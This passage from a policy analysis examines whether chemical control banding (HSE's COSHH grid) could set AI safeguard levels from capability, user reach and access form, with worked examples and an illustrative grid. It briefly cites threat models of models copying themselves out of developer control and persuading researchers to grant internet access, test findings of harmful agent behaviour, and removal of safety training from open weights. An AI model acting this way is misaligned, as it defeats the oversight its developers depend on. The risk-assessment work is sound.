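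They can even cite some of the evidence on testing. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found only the four incidents at that level of severity. The models had no outside users, but they did so much work that rare mistakes had many chances to happen. On this view, the volume of use is the right measure, and the number of customers is a poor estimate of it.

Those who think capability dominates can reasonably reply that most of those transcripts came from situations where a model could not have reached an outside system. When Anthropic recreated the dangerous conditions, harmful behaviour was common. Harmful behaviour was rare in the transcripts mostly because those conditions were rare, and an organisation can set up a test wrongly on its first attempt.

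They argue more broadly that capability determines which harms are possible. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, *p* is zero for that harm, and multiplying it by a billion users still gives zero. Once a model can help, one skilled user or one stolen copy may be enough to cause the harm. Waiting for the user count to rise before adding safeguards would then be a mistake, because the worst event could come from the first hundred users.

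The formula can't settle this because it counts events and doesn't account for their severity. Suppose a popular chatbot seriously harms 1,000 people a year in separate incidents, and a restricted model with fifty customers has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that harms a million people. The expected number of victims each year is 1,000 for the chatbot and 10,000 for the restricted model, so capability outweighs reach by a factor of ten. But the 1% is a guess, while careful research could in principle measure the chatbot's 1,000. If the true chance is 0.01%, the restricted model's expected number falls to 100, a tenth of the chatbot's.

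## Whether a grid of hazard and deployment reach would work for AI

An AI version of HSE's matrix would have capability on one axis and deployment reach on the other, with a level of safeguards in each cell. Researchers have published several models that split AI risk into hazard and exposure. None of those described below uses the number of users as an axis of a lookup table, so the grid tested here is an illustration that no regulator or developer has adopted.

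### What published models count as exposure

Many of these models come from disaster research, which treats risk as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, the exposure is the people and buildings in the area, and the vulnerability is how easily they are harmed. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) writes this as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but explains that the multiplication sign only indicates that the three interact. In its example of a chemical plant, less dangerous chemicals reduce the hazard, a site far from towns reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability.

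Exposure in such models usually means whatever could be harmed. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), a survey of assessment frameworks, counts people, property and systems in the affected zone as exposure. It also found that the frameworks relied mainly on assessors' subjective answers to questions and checklists. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies an adapted climate-risk model to software that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. A few dozen judges could use such software to decide thousands of cases, so counting its users would miss most of the people exposed.

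In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) come closest to using reach. They argue that systems that recommend posts and videos on very large platforms can be high-risk even if hazard and vulnerability are low, because they affect so many people. Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti call these systems "exposure-critical" in a 2026 lecture, *AI-Related Risk*.

The most detailed work on counting users is *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote. If such readers counted, every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

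Work on AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, tends to measure something else. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for expected losses on loans:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents notice risk, similarly counts the people, files or services that an action directly touches. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has a score called "System Reach", but tool-using agents score high on it because they can call outside services, not because they have many users.

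These measures can differ greatly for the same system. An agent with one user and permission to edit ten million bank accounts has the smallest possible deployment reach but a very large blast radius.

### Matching the parts

The parts of the chemical scheme correspond to AI as follows:

| COSHH Essentials | AI grid |
|---|---|
| Hazard group | Capability level |
| Amount in use | Deployment reach |
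| Dustiness or volatility | Access form |
| Control approach | Level of safeguards |

Access form means how people get a model and what the model can act on. The main forms are chat, a programming interface, an agent with tools and permissions, and downloadable weights. Access form corresponds to dustiness because it affects how readily a model's abilities can affect the world.

On this mapping, reach can be at most half of the exposure axis. A firm that handles tonnes of a group B solid needs only general ventilation for pellets but containment for a fine powder, so it can't choose the right control from the amount alone.

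"At most half" is generous, because COSHH Essentials doesn't count people at all. One chemical tool does. CB Nanotool, a control banding tool for engineered nanomaterials, scores exposure out of 100. *Longitudinal follow-up of health effects among workers handling engineered nanomaterials* lists the maximum points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Dustiness or mistiness | 30 |
| Amount | 25 |
| Number of employees with similar exposure | 15 |
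| Frequency | 15 |
| Duration | 15 |

According to *Occupational Exposure to Ultrafine Particles in Metal Additive Manufacturing*, the tool then uses a four-by-four matrix whose outputs closely match HSE's four control approaches. If each exposure band covers 25 points, headcount can move a task by one band at most. These weights are judgements about nanoparticles and can't simply be carried over to AI. Still, although the tool counts people, its designers gave headcount half the weight of dustiness.

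### What a model is able to act on

The case for access form as a second exposure factor draws on Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. Their term for what a system has available to act on is its "available affordances", such as an internet connection or a tool for running code. They separate three kinds of capability:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any resources at all.
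- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the resources it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with resources it can obtain from where it is.

For example, a language model that is bad at adding six-digit numbers can still get the right answer if it can browse the web and find a calculator. Connecting it to the web adds to its reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged.

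Sharkey and colleagues include the number of people a system interacts with in its "extent of distribution", one of four factors they list. The others are the system's tools and interfaces, whether it trains on live interactions, and its guardrails. They treat capability and affordances as separate axes and recommend more auditing as either increases. This is close to a hazard and exposure grid, but it sets the amount of auditing rather than the safeguards.

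Access form also needs bands. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose five levels of autonomy that could supply them:

| Level | What the system does | Possible access band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only responds to prompts | Low |
| 1 | Uses tools within one turn, with human confirmation | Low |
| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints | Medium |
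| 3 | Works for long periods with authority over outside actions | High |
| 4 | Can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment | High |

This report adds the access bands for the comparison. An API would go in the band for the most autonomous use that the developer allows. Downloadable weights would go in the high band, because anyone who has them can add tools.

Someone could assess much of this before release. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard record of an agent's autonomy, tools, credentials and logging, which reviewers would inspect before connecting the agent to working systems. If the record is accurate, inspecting it would probably be more reliable than judging dustiness by eye.

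Hazard and exposure are less independent for AI than in the chemical scheme, where a powder's toxicity doesn't affect how dusty it is. Sharkey and colleagues expect very capable models to be more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves out of a developer's control, so high capability may itself increase exposure.

### A headcount is not a dose

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to the concentration one worker breathes is probably how long and how intensely one person uses it, which a count of users doesn't measure.

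Suppose one companion chatbot has 300 million users, 1% of whom talk to it for three hours a day, and another has 5 million users, all of whom talk to it that much. The first has 60 times the reach, but it has 3 million heavily exposed users and the second has 5 million. If the harm comes from heavy use, the second may well cause more of it.

A better count could narrow this gap. Röttger and colleagues propose counting users who send more than a set number of requests in a given period, but don't specify the number. A threshold of one request a month would give a headcount, while a threshold of 1,000 would count only heavy users and come closer to measuring dose.

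For some harms, the number of users is the right measure. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias, such as a chatbot that argues against regulating AI whenever anyone asks. The effect on each user may be trivial, but the bias could change public debate if the chatbot has millions of users. In that case society as a whole is exposed, and COSHH Essentials, which is designed to protect each worker, has no equivalent.

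### No common unit for capability and reach

HSE can compare a chemical's hazard label with the task it is used for because it converts both into a concentration in air. AI has no similar conversion for a hazard such as "can find serious software flaws" and a reach such as "has two million users". Both would have to be converted into something like expected serious injuries per year, which requires the probabilities that are hardest to estimate.

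Even the harms from a single agent are hard to measure in a common unit. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a customer-service agent that can cause financial loss, data exposure and breaches of compliance rules. They set a separate limit for each harm instead of adding them up, because an institution may not be willing to trade one against another.

Without a common unit, the result depends heavily on the formula. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores agents on impact, autonomy and access to tools. One agent in its inventory, which has 60 tools but can only read data, scores 9.2 out of a possible 38. The paper notes that adding the points for tools to the product of impact and autonomy would give 32 and wrongly place the agent near the top tier. The low score is sensible, but it comes from the designers' judgement about how to combine the parts, not from a measured quantity.

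Röttger and colleagues write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". If they are right, a biased chatbot is never equivalent to a model that can help build a weapon, however many people use it. That would be a serious problem for HSE's additive formula, under which one step more exposure offsets one step less hazard.

Toh and Jain avoid the problem of how to weigh the factors against each other. They rate a system on capability, autonomy, the domain where people use it, and its purpose and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. However, this method can't detect a dangerous combination of factors that each look moderate.

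### Safeguards without fixed reduction factors

Reduction factors for AI safeguards would be harder to estimate than HSE's factors for extraction and containment, which are already uncertain. A powder behaves the same way after a firm installs a hood, but people who misuse AI models change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with a simulation in which an attack simultaneously makes an agent more likely to act harmfully, makes the damage harder to reverse, and lets the agent reach more accounts. The average loss per session is $1,775, whereas multiplying the separate averages gives $838. Attacks occur in 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%. Each extra unit of human review also helps less, with the first reducing a measure of extreme losses by $4,056 and the last by $589. The parameters are invented, so the simulation shows how a fixed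 factor could fail but not how often real safeguards fail.

In measurements, real safeguards reduce different harms by different factors. By OpenAI's estimates, its 2025 update to ChatGPT cut bad replies about suicide by a factor of about three and bad replies about emotional reliance by a factor of about five, when nobody was trying to defeat the update.

If someone does try, the factor can disappear. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model with downloadable weights, using less than $200 of computing. They also cite work showing that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so even a well-meaning user may lower the factor.

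How well a safeguard works depends on how people access the model, because a company can cut off a customer who tries to retrain a hosted model but can't cut off someone who has a copy of the weights. By contrast, dustiness in HSE's scheme mostly affects how much extraction a firm needs, not whether someone can remove the extraction.

### Counting restricted access twice

Restricting a model to selected users both lowers its reach and acts as a safeguard, so a poorly designed grid would count it twice. For example, if cutting a model's users from a million to a thousand lowered the exposure band by one and also counted as one level of safeguards, this single measure would make the model look two steps safer.

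The published frameworks give access different roles. Toh and Jain treat it as the output, because a system's tier determines who may use it and on what terms. Sharkey and colleagues list both distribution and guardrails among a system's affordances. That works for deciding how much to audit, but in a grid like HSE's it would mix exposure with control.

HSE's scheme suggests two ways to avoid counting access limits twice. One is to rate exposure before any special controls are applied, as HSE's bands do by assuming general ventilation for every task. For AI this would be useless, because almost any model could have a billion users if its developer placed no limit on access. The other is to treat restricted access like a change from powder to pellets. A firm that buys pellets enters a lower dustiness and gets no further credit for them. A developer could likewise enter the restricted reach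 and then not count access limits among its safeguards. However, a model's restricted access is less likely to last than a chemical's pellet form.

### Reach after the assessment

A paint plant has to buy bigger tanks to go from handling litres to handling cubic metres, but an AI developer can open a model to the public in an afternoon, or give existing users an agent that acts on their email. A thief who publishes the weights can change both the model's reach and its form of access.

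Sharkey and colleagues warn that sudden jumps in distribution can bring sudden jumps in what a system can do. They recommend releasing models in stages, with an audit before each stage. Röttger and colleagues think any classification based on reach would need regular reassessment, such as monthly. *AgentRiskBOM* would compare an agent's record from one release to the next, because dangerous changes often appear in the agent's settings before they cause an incident.

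HSE's rule is to enter the highest temperature a task will reach. A developer could account for planned changes in the same way, by entering the widest reach and least restricted access it expects before the next assessment. Theft is harder to allow for, because assuming it would put every model in the highest exposure band.

### What the grid could still do

The best practical argument for using reach is that companies can observe it. Röttger and colleagues think providers can easily count the users of their own chat interfaces, and probably do so already. Counts are less reliable for programming interfaces, where one customer may be an app with thousands of users. Adding the app maker's count would correct much of the error. Röttger and colleagues reject public substitutes such as download figures. They also reject surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are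 using.

Zanotti and colleagues are less optimistic and argue that exposure is very hard to estimate for general-purpose AI because people keep finding new uses for it. The two positions are compatible, because a provider can count the people who type into its model but not everyone its answers affect. Röttger and colleagues also leave out people who run a model only for themselves, which is reasonable for a threshold in the millions but not for assessing misuse by one skilled person.

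With wide bands, many of these errors would not change a model's band. If each band covers a thousandfold range, an undercount by a factor of ten moves a model down one band at most, and often not at all.

Such bands could also rank some cases without a common unit. If two models have the same capabilities and access form, the one with more users should need safeguards at least as strong as the other's. Likewise, if reach and access form are equal, the more capable model should need safeguards at least as strong. But the grid can't compare a less capable model with many users to a more capable one with few. HSE's matrix routinely allows that kind of comparison, and it is the one that people arguing about scale and capability most want to settle.

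For the most dangerous models, a developer could copy group E and require specialist review at any reach. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system whose only outside contact is a terminal used by researchers might persuade those researchers to give it internet access, so low exposure would be little reassurance. But under this rule, reach would no longer affect the decision for these models. The more frontier models assessors put in the top hazard level, the fewer the grid would treat differently according to reach.

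### Two cases in an illustrative grid

The grid below uses HSE's published numbers for solids in hazard groups B, D and E, with AI labels replacing the chemical ones. Keeping the numbers unchanged avoids choosing them to suit the argument, though nothing shows they are right for AI.

| Capability level | Reach | Low access form | Medium access form | High access form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (B) | Small | 1 | 1 | 1 |
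| Moderate (B) | Medium | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate (B) | Large | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Very high (D) | Small | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very high (D) | Medium | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Very high (D) | Large | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Extreme (E) | Any | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reach here means the number of monthly users. It is small below 10,000, medium from 10,000 to 10 million, and large above that. Safeguard level 1 means usage rules and basic filters, level 2 adds active monitoring, level 3 adds strict limits on what the model may do, and level 4 means specialist review. The safeguards exclude limits on who may use the model, because reach already accounts for them.

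One case is a companion chatbot with 300 million users. It can seriously harm a vulnerable person but offers little help to an attacker, so its capability level is moderate. The other case is a model with strong cyber abilities, which 50 vetted organisations use to find flaws in their software. Each organisation has 100 users, for a total of 5,000. The model's capability level is at least very high.

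| Method | Companion chatbot | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Reach only, with access form fixed at medium | 3 | 2 |
| Access form by autonomy | 1 | 3 |
| Access form by the harm in question | 3 | 3 |
| Cyber model moved to extreme | 3 | 4 |

Judged by reach alone, the companion chatbot needs stricter safeguards than the cyber model. Taking the form of access into account reverses the order. The chatbot falls to the low band because it only replies to messages, while the cyber model rises to the high band because it works for hours with authority to run code.

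Level 1 is clearly too lenient for the chatbot. HSE treats tonnes of pellets mildly because intact pellets don't get into the air. But a conversation reaches every user in full, and emotional harm occurs through conversation. For this harm, a chatbot would have a high access form if it had a persistent personality, remembered past conversations and sent messages unprompted. The same features would matter very little for hacking. A model may therefore need a separate access rating for each kind of harm, much as HSE assesses a few solids once as dust and once as vapour.

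The chatbot's users also differ in ways that the grid doesn't include. Schiaffonati and colleagues argue that systems which engage people's emotions are high-risk when their users are vulnerable. They mention children and elderly people, as well as chatbots that imitate the dead. Accounting for vulnerability would require a third axis or a separate rule, such as China's ban on virtual partners for minors.

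Both models reach level 3 once access form reflects the harm. That level indicates how strict the safeguards should be but not which to choose, and the two models would need different ones. The cyber model might need an isolated network and human approval before it tests a live system. The chatbot might need age checks, limits on long sessions and a way to refer people in crisis to human help. Röttger and colleagues also think the two kinds of risk require different methods of detection and mitigation.

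The cyber model's result also depends on how many users each organisation has, which has little to do with danger. If each had 250 users instead of 100, the total would be 12,500, reach would be medium, and the reach-only result would rise from 2 to 4, although the same organisations would be doing the same work. An assessor who rated the model's capability extreme would get 4 in either case.

The companion chatbot's result does depend on reach. If it had 5,000 users instead of 300 million, the grid would lower its safeguards from level 3 to level 1, even with a high access form. Far fewer people could be harmed, but each remaining user would have weaker protection from the same chatbot.
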